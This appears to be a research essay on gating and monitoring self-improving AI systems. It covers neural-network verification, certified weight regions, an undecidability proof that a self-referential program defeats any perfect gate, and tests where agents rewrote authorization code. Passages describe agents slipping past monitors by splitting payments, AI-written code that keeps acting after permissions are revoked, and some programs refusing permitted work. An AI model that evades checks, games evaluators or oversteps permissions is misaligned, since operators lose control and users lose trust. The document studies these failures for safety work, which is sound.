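The model was much better at proving code correct than at deciding what to prove. When given a correct specification, it produced repairs that passed the hidden tests on about 95% of the 500 issues. Requiring it to also prove the code, and to submit the same code it had proved, lowered this by only 0.9 percentage points. Without a supplied specification, it solved 85%, and asking it to write its own and prove the code against it brought no improvement.

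The tests were too lenient. Of the 425 repairs that passed every test without a supplied specification, an auditor found 134 that behaved differently from the known correct repair on at least one input. The proofs also have weak points. Ma and colleagues tested the axioms but did not prove them, and AI auditors judged whether the proved code matched the actual Python.

An update that should only make a program faster is easier to specify, because the old program defines the correct results. AI agents in *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) produced such speedups with machine-checked proofs, both for single functions and in whole applications. So AI-written proofs might keep up with an agent that edits its own code in small steps. A large new proof may not, since one that took 96 hours would span 19 of Cursor's updates.

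### Large networks need computation

A proof about software can be short even if it covers infinitely many inputs, because one argument may show that a loop works for lists of any length. The branch-and-bound proofs for neural networks have to establish bounds for every case. AI can help by choosing better splits or writing a faster verifier, but bounding a single case still takes at least about as much computation as running the network once. Checking such a proof is also slow, because the checker has to confirm the bounds for every case again. Tegmark and Omohundro's hope that proofs will be hard to find but quick to check therefore applies better to code than to neural networks.

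The 2026 competition allows 116 seconds per property, so checking ten properties of an ACAS Xu network takes at most about 19 minutes, fast enough for even half-hourly updates. A language model with seven billion weights is about 540,000 times as large. If checking time grew only in proportion to the number of weights, the same check would take almost 20 years, and operators would need about 35,000 equally fast verifiers to keep up with an update every five hours. They would probably need many more, because verifiers also tend to have to check more cases in larger networks.

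AI could keep improving verifiers, and if $V$ fell as quickly as $T$, no new backlog would form. But this would require steady advances, and the speedups measured so far, such as IVAN's, are one-time gains on small networks.

Developers of large models can settle for a statistical certificate instead. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) calculates such certificates for models that judge whether text is safe. Developers fine-tune a model in the usual way, then use the same labelled examples to compute a limit on its expected error. The tightness of this limit depended more on the complexity of the fine-tuning than on the size of the model, so the certificate scales much better than an exhaustive proof. However, it applies only to data like the examples, and a model with a low average error can still make rare, dangerous errors.

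### Certifying a region in advance

A verifier can also do its work before the updates arrive, by proving that a whole set of possible weights meets the specification. Scrivens's ball is a certified region of this kind. If a region takes $V_R$ hours to compute and covers $m$ updates, a backlog grows only when

$$V_R>kmT.$$

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, look for the largest such region around a network's current weights $\theta$. Let $\phi(\theta,x,y)$ measure the network's error on an input $x$ with correct answer $y$, and let $\delta$ be the highest average error that the specification allows. A connected set of weights $\Theta$ that contains $\theta$ is a locally invariant domain if

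$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\phi(\theta',x,y)\bigr]\le\delta\qquad\text{for every }\theta'\in\Theta.$$

The average $\mathbb{E}$ is taken over data from the task the network has already learned. The guarantee covers every set of weights in the region, but only the average error on the inputs. This makes the specification weaker than the one for ACAS Xu, which covers every input in a range.

Searching all possible shapes would be impractical, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues mainly use boxes, which give each weight its own interval. The two-node network from the discussion of proof reuse shows how a box works, although its specification covers every input. Write the network as

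$$f(x)=\max(0,w_1x)+\max(0,w_2x),$$

with $w_1=-2$ and $w_2=1$. Its output must not exceed 12 for inputs between −5 and 3. Every version with $w_1$ between −2.4 and 0 and $w_2$ between 0 and 4 meets this specification. The output is at most 2.4 × 5 = 12 for negative inputs and 4 × 3 = 12 for positive ones.

For a larger network, the method has to search for the box. It uses interval arithmetic to calculate an upper bound $B(\Theta)$ on the average error of any version in the box, and then works with the function

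$$L(\Theta,\lambda)=\text{size}(\Theta)+\lambda\bigl(\delta-B(\Theta)\bigr).$$

The algorithm alternates between adjusting the intervals to increase $L$, which favours large boxes, and updating the penalty $\lambda$. It raises $\lambda$ if the error bound exceeds $\delta$ and lowers it if the bound is below $\delta$. Each calculation of the bound takes at most four times as long as running the network normally. The search may stop at a box whose error bound slightly exceeds $\delta$, so the final box needs a separate check.

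From then on, the system can enforce the guarantee simply by setting any weight that an update moves outside its interval to the nearest end. In the small example, if an update changed $w_1$ to −2.6, the system would set it to −2.4. The guarantee for the old task holds whatever data or training method produced the update, even if someone poisoned the data.

An outside auditor may want evidence that a company has stayed within the limits on changes to its model, while the company wants to keep the weights secret. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) offers cryptographic proofs that a model differs from a trusted one only in permitted ways, without revealing the weights. Someone still has to establish that the permitted changes are safe.

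If a network learns several tasks in turn, each task has its own region, and later updates must stay in the intersection of these regions. Suppose the original interval for $w_1$ is −2.4 to 0 and a second task requires $w_1$ to lie between −3 and −1. Later updates must then keep $w_1$ between −2.4 and −1. Adding a task can never enlarge the intersection, so the room for further learning can only shrink or stay the same.

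### The error from a finite sample

Nobody can measure the average error over all possible data, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues estimate it from $N$ examples and add a margin. For an error measure between 0 and 1, such as the share of wrong answers, the measured error $\hat\phi$ must satisfy

$$\hat\phi\le\delta-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2N}},$$

where $\beta$ is the accepted probability that the sample is misleading. With 1,000 examples and a 1% risk, the margin is 4.8 percentage points. To guarantee an accuracy of 90%, every version in the region must therefore score at least 94.8% on the sample. With 10,000 examples, the margin falls to 1.5 points.

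The margin is valid only if the examples used in the final check played no part in choosing the region. A self-improving system would also need many regions over time, and their risks add up, as in Scrivens's argument about small error rates. This is manageable here because the margin grows slowly with the number of regions. Spreading the same 1% risk over a million regions, each with 1,000 fresh examples, would raise the margin from 4.8 points to 9.6.

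In their digit-recognition experiment, learning two tasks took 43 seconds, only 13 of which were spent computing the region. Ordinary training on the same tasks took 16 seconds. Both the training and the region calculation run on the same hardware, so faster hardware would speed up both. A verifier like this could keep pace with a small network's updates as long as they stayed inside the region.

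### Safe regions for agents that act

*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applies the method to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which action to take in each state. Engineers supply a rule that labels an action unsafe if it could lead directly to an unsafe state. The specification requires the agent to choose a safe action in every state that has an unsafe action. Because the method lists all these states, its guarantee has no sampling error.

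The specification depends on which action has the highest score, and small changes in the weights can switch that abruptly. Anisimov and colleagues replace it with a smoother condition. If a state has $M$ safe actions, their combined probability must exceed

$$\frac{M}{M+1}.$$

With three safe actions, their combined probability must exceed 75%. At least one of them then has a probability above 25%, while all the unsafe actions together have less than 25%, so the most probable action is safe. The method finds an interval for each weight such that this condition holds in every listed state as long as all the weights stay within their intervals. After every training step, it moves any weight that has left its interval back inside.

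One test used Frozen Lake, a grid that an agent must cross without falling into holes. The agent trained on one lake, then on another with the holes in different places. The table shows how often it still chose safe moves next to the first lake's holes when retrained with the method being tested, with ordinary retraining, and with EWC, which penalises changes to important weights.

| Grid | Old lake: ordinary retraining | Old lake: EWC | Old lake: SafeAdapt | New lake: SafeAdapt reached the goal |
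|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 53% | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 × 6 | 52% | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 × 8 | 49% | 79% | 100% | 88% |

Ordinary retraining and EWC reached the goal on the new lake every time, so SafeAdapt's guarantee came with a lower success rate on the largest grid. The guarantee covers only the old lake. It also requires a finite list of states, an initial agent that is already safe, and an agent that always takes its most probable action. A coding agent in an open-ended environment meets few of these conditions.

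### Whether useful improvements fit inside

Anisimov and colleagues point out that their theorem doesn't guarantee that the region contains a good policy for the new task, or even for the old one. They also changed the task only once in their experiments, so the results don't show what happens after a long series of updates.

The largest region is not necessarily the most useful. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that as their algorithm enlarged a region, it tended to widen the intervals of unimportant weights and leave the important weights almost fixed. The regions that worked best for the next task appeared early in the search. In one digit-recognition test, a network confined to an ordinary region reached only 20% accuracy on its second task. Accuracy rose to 73% when the researchers used sample data from that task to choose which weights to leave free. Developers can't collect such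 a sample in advance for a system that improves in unexpected directions.

*Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues, 2022) introduced an earlier method, InterContiNet, and tested whether the room for learning runs out. After each task, InterContiNet shrinks the intervals allowed for the network's weights until every version inside them would keep a chosen share of the accuracy on that task. In a test with images of clothing, the network scored 95.3% on its first task, so a threshold of 95% guaranteed that its accuracy on that task's training data would never fall below about 90.5%. Higher thresholds made the intervals shrink faster, but the network could still learn at the end of the sequence, as it could after 20 tasks in a separate test with photographs.

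Wołczyk and colleagues acknowledge that a very long series of tasks could reduce the region to nothing. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found in their own tests that InterContiNet's intervals were highly prone to collapse. Even without a collapse, InterContiNet recognised only 40.7% of digits when choosing among all ten after learning them two at a time, compared with 98.5% for a network trained on all the digits at once. Most of the other methods in that test scored below 20%, so the difficulty came largely from learning the digits in sequence.

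A system that keeps data from earlier tasks can make room for more updates by using that data to compute a new region around its current weights. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues did this, and accuracy rose considerably in the harder tests. But each new region requires more verification, so whether the verifier keeps pace still depends on how many updates fit inside each one. The weights reach the edge of a region sooner if the system learns faster, but not if a large update is just divided into ten small ones.

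Depth is a further obstacle because interval bounds become looser with every layer. In a deep network, the method may leave the early layers almost no freedom to change. In their tests with language models, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues froze the models and certified only a single layer that classified the models' outputs. Those tests show that a guarantee can survive useful changes to a small component, but they don't cover retraining a whole language model, which Cursor does.

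A region of weights also can't cover changes to the code around the weights. For example, three successive code edits produced the best agent Liu and colleagues found with the Mendel Gödel Machine. One added an instruction to read the existing code and tests first, and another required the agent to write a detailed plan before the solution.

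## Whether the properties that can be proved are the ones that matter

A certified region and a fresh proof both guarantee only what their specifications cover. Verifiers handle one kind of specification well, the kind that limits a network's outputs for a precisely described set of inputs. Much of what people want from a general AI agent, such as honesty, does not fit that form.

### What verifiers prove today

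The broadest picture comes from the 2026 verification competition that Ladner and colleagues organised. In its main track, 13 tools worked on 3,373 problems, each with a network, a property and a time limit. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million.

Many of the properties concern robustness. The verifier must show that the network classifies a photo the same way if every colour value shifts by a small amount, often a single step on the usual scale of 256. Other properties limit the error of a network that predicts where a database stores a record, or require a network's plan for a power grid to stay within the limits of the transmission lines.

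The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 94% of the problems, counting both proofs and counterexamples. It proved the property in 1,982 cases, found a violation in 1,182 and left 209 undecided, so a gate built on it would have accepted the network in 59% of cases. The organisers choose problems to challenge the tools, so the 59% is not an estimate of how often real updates would pass. The table gives the winner's results on seven sets of problems.

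| Networks | Parameters | Time per problem | Proved | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Photo classifiers (100 classes) | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Photo classifiers trained for provability | not given | 6 min on average | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
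| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG16 photo classifier | 138 million | 20 min on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The ACAS Xu problems, some of which once took days, are now easy. Three tools settled all 186 of them, and one, PyRAT, needed less than three seconds for each of the first 45.

Size alone does not make a network hard to verify. VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table, and α,β-CROWN proved all of its properties, though each one concerns changes to a single photo. The transformers are about 2,000 times smaller but were much harder to verify, because their attention mechanism involves more complicated calculations than adding numbers and setting negative results to zero. The researchers who supplied them had already reduced them to two or three layers and replaced a standard component with a simpler one. The resulting networks classify only about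 60% of photos correctly.

Developers can train a network so that its robustness is easier to prove, but this has limits too. In the competition report's best case, a network classified 83.5% of its test photos correctly, and the verifier could certify the answer for 66.0%. Across six such networks and 60,000 properties, α,β-CROWN could neither prove nor disprove 2,994 within 1,000 seconds.

A gate also depends on the verifier being right. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than the winner. The researchers who built that set had removed nearly every problem with a known violation, so a tool that always answered "proved" would have scored the same. ACT's proofs may be correct, but it gave ten wrong answers elsewhere. Even α,β-CROWN received a penalty, its only one, on a set in which the designers had deliberately hidden violations.

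AI is already improving verification tools. Claude Code wrote the verifier Vibecheck over two months, mostly with Opus 4.8, and it came second in the competition, solving 3,108 problems with no recorded errors. The competition does not yet require tools to output a proof that a small separate checker could confirm, so anyone who uses one of these tools in a gate has to trust a large program. Ladner and colleagues name such proofs as a long-term goal.

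The range of properties is growing. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists 16 sets of problems in the competition's main track, which had 24 a year later. A new specification format also allows one property to refer to several networks, so engineers could require that a new version's outputs never differ from the old version's by more than a set amount.

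### Exact proofs and rounded numbers

Most verifiers model a network as if it calculated with exact numbers, but computers round. In the common 32-bit format, the representable numbers near 100 million are eight apart, so adding 1 to 100 million changes nothing. The sum 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 comes out as 0 if computed from left to right, and as 1 if the large numbers are cancelled first. Different chips and software libraries add in different orders, so the same weights can produce slightly different scores on each. Even if a proof shows that one advisory's score always exceeds another's by a millionth, rounding may reverse their order in flight.

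Earlier competitions dealt with this by accepting counterexamples that missed the specification by a small tolerance. Two tools could give opposite answers and both be right, because one had proved the original property and the other had violated a slightly different one. Since 2026, the input of a counterexample must meet the specification exactly, and the organisers run the network on it in one fixed software environment. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still receives its points, but the result does not count against a tool that proved the property. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise. It makes the verdicts reproducible but does not settle the borderline cases.

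A gate can allow for rounding by requiring a margin larger than the worst rounding error, but it will then reject some good versions. Some tools instead include rounding error in their bounds. PyRAT does this on CPUs, but its developers don't guarantee it on GPUs, which are faster.

### Proofs that include the surroundings

A proof about a network's outputs doesn't establish how the machine it steers will behave. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding et al., 2026) compares four tools that verify a controller together with the equations of motion. These tools start with a set of possible states and bound the commands the network could give in those states. They then compute a set containing every state the machine could reach by the time of the next command, and repeat the process until the time in the specification has passed.

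VerticalCAS, one of the twelve test systems, is related to ACAS Xu and tells a pilot once a second whether to climb, descend or carry on. In the test, the pilot's aircraft is descending towards an intruder that is flying level about 130 feet below. The two will lose their horizontal separation in 25 seconds. The specification requires their altitudes to differ by more than 100 feet after each of the first ten seconds.

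Whether the property holds depends on the speed of descent and on how the pilot responds to the advice. At 19.5 feet per second, the tools proved the property even for a pilot who always chooses the worst acceleration the advice permits. At 22.5, it holds for a pilot who chooses the middle of the permitted range but fails for one who chooses the worst acceleration. At 25.5 and 28.5, it fails for both pilots.

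Better advice could not have prevented the failure at 25.5. If the intruder is 129 feet below and the pilot immediately applies the strongest upward acceleration in the model, 10.7 feet per second squared, the aircraft still sinks 29.5 feet in two seconds, leaving a vertical separation of 99.5 feet. A gate that enforced this specification would therefore reject every possible controller. Yet the aircraft are still 23 seconds apart horizontally then, so the violation is not a near miss. The successful proofs also stop 15 seconds before the aircraft meet. The tools' results were correct, but the properties they checked differ from what matters to a passenger, which is whether the aircraft collide.

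These proofs are also harder to obtain than proofs about a network alone. None of the controllers has more than a thousand nodes, and the tools could solve essentially the same problems as in 2025. In one unsolved problem, a spacecraft has to dock with another and must fly more slowly the closer it gets. It appears to behave well in simulations, but the calculated range of positions grows until it is useless. One tool, JuliaReach, succeeded after halving the range of initial speeds. Another system balances a pole on a cart and issues 50 commands a second, each of which adds a little error to the bounds. CORA could verify it only after shrinking the range of starting states to 40% in each dimension.

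Training can greatly affect how long a controller takes to verify. For a robot that has to drive around an obstacle, CORA took 412 seconds to verify a controller with ordinary training and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on whole sets of states instead of single states. Developers who plan to re-certify every version would have good reason to train on sets.

### Honesty and harm

All these specifications require that for every input in a set $X$, the output lies in a set $Y$. Nobody can write down $Y$ for honesty, because "The meeting is at three" may be true on Monday and false on Tuesday. Even when it is false, a system that outputs it may be mistaken rather than lying, so a definition of lying has to refer to what the system takes to be true. Researchers have no agreed way to determine that from a network's weights.

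Serious harm is also hard to define because it depends on what people outside the system do. The same chemistry lesson can help a student or a poisoner, so a specification would need a model of what those people will do. Neither honesty nor the absence of serious harm has an agreed formal specification.

The competition's sentence classifiers come closest. European law requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human when a user asks, so one of the two networks learned to recognise this question. The researchers took examples of it, generated rewordings with the same meaning and used a language model to turn each into a list of 30 numbers. For each example, they drew the smallest box around its rewordings, and the verifier had to show that the network recognises the question at every point in the box. The second network does the same for medical queries. As the table shows, the property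 failed in 662 of 1,080 cases.

A failure inside a box may be harmless, since some points in the box correspond to no sentence. A proof may also miss failures, because a new rewording can fall outside the box and the proof does not cover the language model that produces the numbers. Most importantly, a chatbot can recognise the question and still lie in its answer.

Formal results about language models themselves are more modest. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) deals with attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine how much each word draws on the others. Its method encloses several paraphrases of a sentence in one geometric shape and calculates what a head can do anywhere inside it. On BERT-tiny, a miniature language model, the method found a difference between two heads that a simpler method, which allows equal small changes in all directions, could not detect.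 Such a certificate might establish which word a head attends to most, but this is much less than establishing whether a reply is true.

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) argues that formal guarantees are needed because models can do well on benchmarks by memorising them. It proposes matching types of transformer with simpler mathematical machines whose abilities are well understood. Engineers could then predict what an architecture can and cannot do, but this research programme does not yet provide a way to check a particular model.

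Tegmark and Omohundro wanted developers to write down the requirement that a powerful AI never lies or escapes. Much of "never escapes" translates into rules about which machines a program may contact and which files it may copy, and engineers can prove that ordinary software follows such rules. "Never lies" is much harder to prove because it has no comparable translation into rules.

Defenders of formal verification can fairly answer that a partial specification is still useful. A proof that an agent's code always checks security certificates removes one danger completely, and people can read, criticise and extend a written specification, which they can't do with a test score. Dalrymple and colleagues also intend their world models to be written for particular uses, where the list of relevant effects is shorter. Sceptics reply that a general agent's work isn't limited to particular uses,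 and that its most serious failures may be ones nobody listed.

The sceptic has the better case on the narrower question of replacing runtime assurance, because a partial specification may leave out dangers that the backup was there to catch.

Omohundro's gatekeeper checks each solution instead of the model, so only one task has to be specified at a time. But someone still has to write each specification, and in Ma and colleagues' software experiments, asking the model to write them brought no improvement.

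### A program that defeats every perfect gate

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that a perfect gate is impossible for systems whose updates can be arbitrary programs, even if "better" or "safer" is precisely defined.

They use a very simple score. A program scores 1 if it stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and otherwise it scores 0. Let $p$ be the current program, which outputs 0, and let $q$ be a proposed replacement. The gate $V$ always reaches a decision, with $V(p,q)=1$ if it accepts the update and $V(p,q)=0$ if it rejects it. Now suppose $q$ runs the gate on itself and does the opposite of what the decision calls for:

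$$q(0)=1-V(p,q).$$

If the gate accepts $q$, then $q$ outputs 0 and is no better than $p$, so the gate is unsound. If the gate rejects $q$, then $q$ outputs 1 and the gate has rejected an improvement, so it is incomplete. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way.

The argument works for any score, including safety, that depends only on what a program does and can take at least two values, one better than the other. For safety, the program in the argument behaves safely if the gate rejects it and harmfully if the gate accepts it.

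Moser and colleagues also rule out several workarounds. Asking the gate only to pick one good candidate from a list, if the list contains any, fails because the list can consist of copies of the old program and a single new one that is an improvement unless the gate picks it. Random decisions don't help either. If a randomised gate is wrong at most a third of the time, a computer can work through every possible sequence of coin tosses and take the majority verdict, which would give a perfect gate without randomness. Keeping the gate's code secret makes the troublesome program harder to write, but the program still exists, and the record of accepted and rejected updates gradually reveals how the gate decides.

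Moser and colleagues say that the mathematics is old. For a single update, the result is close to a theorem Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. They add a precise connection to self-improving systems. They also provide proofs of their main theorems for the proof checker Lean.

The theorem applies to agents that write and run code, such as the hyperagents described earlier. It does not conflict with the sound and complete methods for networks like ACAS Xu, which perform a fixed number of calculations and then stop, and cannot run a gate. The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. On a real computer, which has finite memory, a perfect check exists in principle but could take too long to be usable.

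The theorem also does not show that such programs will turn up in practice. A system would be more likely to come to resemble one gradually, by learning what its evaluator rewards. The theorem does not cover human reviewers, because they are not programs that always halt with an answer, but this is no evidence that they would do better.

### A time limit and its blind spot

The guarantee holds again if the gate checks only what a program does within a time limit. Let $J_T$ be the score that counts an output of 1 only if the program produces it within $T$ steps. The gate can run every candidate on a list for $T$ steps and compare the results. Moser and colleagues prove that this procedure always finishes, never accepts a candidate that doesn't raise $J_T$, and finds an improvement in $J_T$ whenever the list contains one. The proof requires a list of fixed length and a separate time limit for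 generating each candidate.

The self-referential program fails here because it is too slow. A gate that runs 100 candidates for a million steps each may need 100 million steps. A candidate limited to a million steps cannot finish running that gate, so it scores 0. The gate has to use more computation than any candidate is allowed, and if later versions need more time, the gate will need more computation too.

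What a program does after the limit remains invisible, and over many updates this can add up. Moser and colleagues construct a series of versions that starts with a slow but capable program. Each update makes the program fast on one task and unable to do another. With ten tasks, the series runs as follows:

| Version | Solved in time (measured score) | Solved too late | Not solved | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
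| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The gate accepts all five updates, correctly by its own measure, but by the end the system has lost half its abilities. No program in the series refers to the gate or tries to deceive it. Replacing the tests with proofs would not change the outcome, because each version provably solves more tasks within the time limit than the one before.

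Requiring each version to keep all its predecessor's abilities would not help either if the gate applies the same time limit, because the gate never recorded the lost tasks as solved. Moser and colleagues recommend periodically repeating the evaluation with a longer limit. In the example, any limit long enough for the slow solutions would reveal the loss at the first update. Moser and colleagues leave open how fast the true score could fall if the system adapted to the schedule of these checks.

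Re-certification protects a fixed safety property better than it protects a score. If every version of a collision-avoidance network has to satisfy the same rule about oncoming aircraft, the thousandth version satisfies it as fully as the first. But abilities that no rule covers can still decline. Every version could obey that rule while giving worse advice about distant aircraft than the version before it.

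### What a gate loses by insisting on proof

The theorem rules out gates that are both sound and complete, but a gate can still be sound, which is the property that matters for safety. Moser and colleagues describe a gate that accepts an update only if it comes with a proof that a fixed and reliable checker can confirm. The original Gödel Machine worked this way. Such a gate finds no valid proof for the self-referential program and rejects it. That rejection means the program would have been an improvement, so the system has missed a good update, but it has not accepted a bad one.

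Every gate of this kind rejects infinitely many updates that would have made the system better. A computer could list every update the gate accepts by working through all possible proofs in order of length. It could not list every true improvement, because confirming one requires establishing that the old program never outputs 1, and a program still running after a billion steps might yet do so. The gate must therefore reject some true improvements. If it rejected only finitely many, someone could add them to the list of accepted updates by hand, and the result would be the complete list that no computer can produce.

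The practical importance of this is unclear, because the theorem doesn't establish whether the rejected programs are strange ones that nobody would miss or include the most useful discoveries. Engineers can reduce the number of good updates rejected by having the system propose only updates that are easy to reason about, such as programs with a fixed limit on their running time. But commercial pressure works against requiring proof, since an operator who insists on it may reject versions that were in fact fine and fall behind a rival that accepts updates based on good test results.

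Undecidability is therefore a weak objection to certifying every version. If the gate is sound, undecidability limits how fast the system can improve, but every version that passes still has the certified property. The missing specification is a more serious problem, because a valid proof can still be about the wrong property.

### What a monitor has to specify

Runtime assurance also needs a specification, because the recoverable region that keeps a rover or an aircraft safe depends on how the unsafe states are defined. But a monitor observes what is actually happening, which makes some specifications much easier to write and check.

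In the VerticalCAS test, verification required an assumption about how the pilot would respond, and at one speed the result depended on it. An onboard monitor can measure the aircraft's actual acceleration. A monitor can also look up facts that nobody knew when the system was trained. A rule such as "make no payment to a supplier who is not on the approved list" is hard to prove about a language model because the proof would have to cover every possible prompt, whereas a monitor only needs to compare the supplier's name with the current list.

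The monitor also avoids the self-referential problem, provided it checks actions whose effects are clear. Deleting a file, for example, has the same effect whichever program requests it. But predicting everything a script might do is as impossible for the monitor as it is for the gate. The monitor can instead let the script start and check each attempt to open a file or send a message as it happens.

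This approach works less well when harm comes from a combination of permitted actions. If a rule forbids payments above $1,000, an agent can make ten payments of $900. A monitor that keeps a running total will catch that, but only because its designers thought of it. An agent could also collect harmless pieces of information from several databases and combine them into something dangerous, without any single step looking wrong. Doing nothing can also cause harm. An agent that notices a fault in a power station and fails to report it has taken no action for the monitor to stop.

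The monitor has little advantage in checking honesty. Before the agent sends a sentence, the monitor may be able to check a date or a price in it against a database. But the text does not show whether the agent believes what it writes, or whether it has left out something the reader needed to know.

Engineers could use another network to read each message and block suspicious ones. The competition's sentence classifiers are small examples of such filters, and their designers suggest using verified versions to screen what reaches a larger system. But a filter for dishonesty in general would itself lack a formal specification, so its developers could measure its error rate only on examples, as with the statistical gates discussed earlier. Each new version of a self-improving agent would also have another chance to find dishonest messages that the filter misses.

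## What happens when conditions change or no version passes

A gate checks a version before it runs and doesn't check it again unless there is an update. The weights and code may stay the same for months while conditions around them change. Those changes can bring inputs that the certificate doesn't cover or make permitted outputs unacceptable, but they don't trigger the gate. Suppose a proof about a collision-avoidance network covers intruders flying at up to 1,200 feet per second. If faster aircraft start using the same airspace, the proof doesn't cover encounters with them, and the gate isn't triggered because the network hasn't changed.

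A gate can also correctly reject an update and still not help, because the current version keeps running and may be faulty too. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied both problems in agents that rewrite their own authorization code.

### Cached permissions

The agents in the experiment perform protected actions, such as reading a user's data, writing to a folder or running an approved tool. A language model repeatedly rewrites the code that checks whether an action is allowed. The model is usually told to make the code more efficient without weakening the permission rules. In each generation, it writes two revisions, and the gate tests them along with the current program. Normally the most efficient program that passes runs next.

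Zhang and colleagues use "certificate" to mean a record that a program passed the test suite, so their results apply to re-certification by testing, not by proof. The test environment itself records every protected action, so a program can't take an unauthorized action without it being recorded, and it can't count as fully correct by refusing everything.

Checking a permission takes 12 units and performing an action takes one. The initial program checks before every action, so ten requests take 130 units. A revised program can check once, store the answer, and check again only if the permission's version number has changed. Reading that number takes one unit, so the same ten requests take 32. The shortcut is safe as long as every loss of permission changes the number.

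Now suppose the service introduces delegation, so that an assistant's permission depends on a manager's. Revoking the manager's permission also ends the assistant's, but the version number on the assistant's permission stays the same. The revised program keeps acting for the assistant, while the initial program checks again and stops.

### A new rule after four generations

The models GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 Coder each produced 24 histories, or series of successive programs. The gate ran its full test suite from the start. After four generations, the researchers introduced a new rule and tests for it. The rule was delegation in half the histories and a security classification that could block access to a resource in the other half.

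Under the new rule, 22 of GPT's 24 current programs were unsafe. Sonnet's programs tended to refuse permitted work instead, while Qwen's remained correct. All 72 initial programs remained fully correct. GPT's programs had passed every test that existed when the gate accepted them, so their certificates were accurate for the earlier conditions, which no longer held.

Re-checking solved most of the problem. When the gate applied the new tests to the current program and its revisions, ordinary editing produced a safe replacement in the next generation, and no unsafe program ran after that. But when the system chose among stored programs by their old test results, the same 22 unsafe programs were still running six generations later. In 123 of the 132 generations in which these programs ran, at least one new revision passed the current tests and could have run instead.

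Which program the gate re-checks also matters. When it re-checked only the program that the model was about to edit, all 22 unsafe programs kept running. Re-checking the program about to run removed all of them but required 23% more test runs per history.

A separate experiment used two existing search systems, OpenEvolve and parts of the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keep an archive of earlier programs and their scores. Outdated scores kept unsafe programs in use in 22 of 48 histories, although the archive contained a correct program every time. In one case, a program from round 3 had a stored score of 0.108 but a true current score of zero. Correct programs from rounds 9 and 13 were available, but the system chose the one from round 3 in round 100. Once the researchers updated the scores, it switched to the program from round 13 before the model wrote any new code.

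With updated scores, all 48 histories ended with a program that passed every test in the original suite, which by then included the new rule. On independently written tests that combined events in new ways, three of the 48 programs were unsafe, compared with 25 under the old scores. One of the three stored a separate decision for each request but only one version number for all of them. Checking request A updated that number, which made an outdated decision about request B look current.

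These results favour certification, provided it is repeated when conditions change and the tests cover the new conditions. A proof might have helped further, because proving the cached program safe would have required someone to write down the assumption that permission never changes unless the version number does. Operators would then have known to watch for exceptions.

### Noticing the change

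In the experiment, the new rule arrived together with its documentation and tests, but operators of a real system may get no such notice. *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) points out that assumptions about the environment can't be settled until the environment is fixed. It therefore verifies a component before deployment and monitors the component's environment afterwards.

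*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) applies the idea to a proof that assumes a maximum speed for moving obstacles. While the robot drives, a monitor compares the obstacles' measured speeds with that maximum. If an obstacle moves faster, the proof no longer applies, and the robot switches to a fail-safe action such as stopping.

Some assumptions are probabilities, which a single observation can't refute. If a verified model predicts that a sensor fails once in 1,000 readings, one failure means little, but 20 failures in 1,000 suggest the model is wrong. *Alignment Monitoring* (2025) describes a runtime method that scores a model's predictions over time and measures how far they can still be trusted. This evidence takes time to build up, and the system may do harm in the meantime.

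When a monitor detects a change, operators need to know which certificates it affects. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends linking every safety claim to its evidence and to the assumptions under which that evidence is valid. If the permission service changed, these links would identify every program whose certificate relied on version numbers. Keeping these records current is hard, according to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), because operational data arrive continuously and there are no common standards for managing them.

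An operator who removes the monitor on a system's actions would therefore still need one on its surroundings. That second monitor can be simpler, since it may only have to trigger a new check, but something must control the system until that check is finished.

### When every candidate fails

A version can turn out to be faulty even if conditions stay the same. In some of the experiments, the gate ran only half its tests for the first three generations. When it began running all of them, it found faults in programs already in use.

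Let $w_{g-1}$ be the current program and $A_g$ the set of programs that pass in generation $g$, counting the current program and its two revisions. A common rule for choosing the next program is

$$w_g=\begin{cases}\text{the best program in } A_g & \text{if } A_g\neq\varnothing,\\ w_{g-1} & \text{if } A_g=\varnothing.\end{cases}$$

The second line keeps the current program when nothing passes, which avoids running untested code. But the current program has just failed too, so the rule runs a program known to be faulty.

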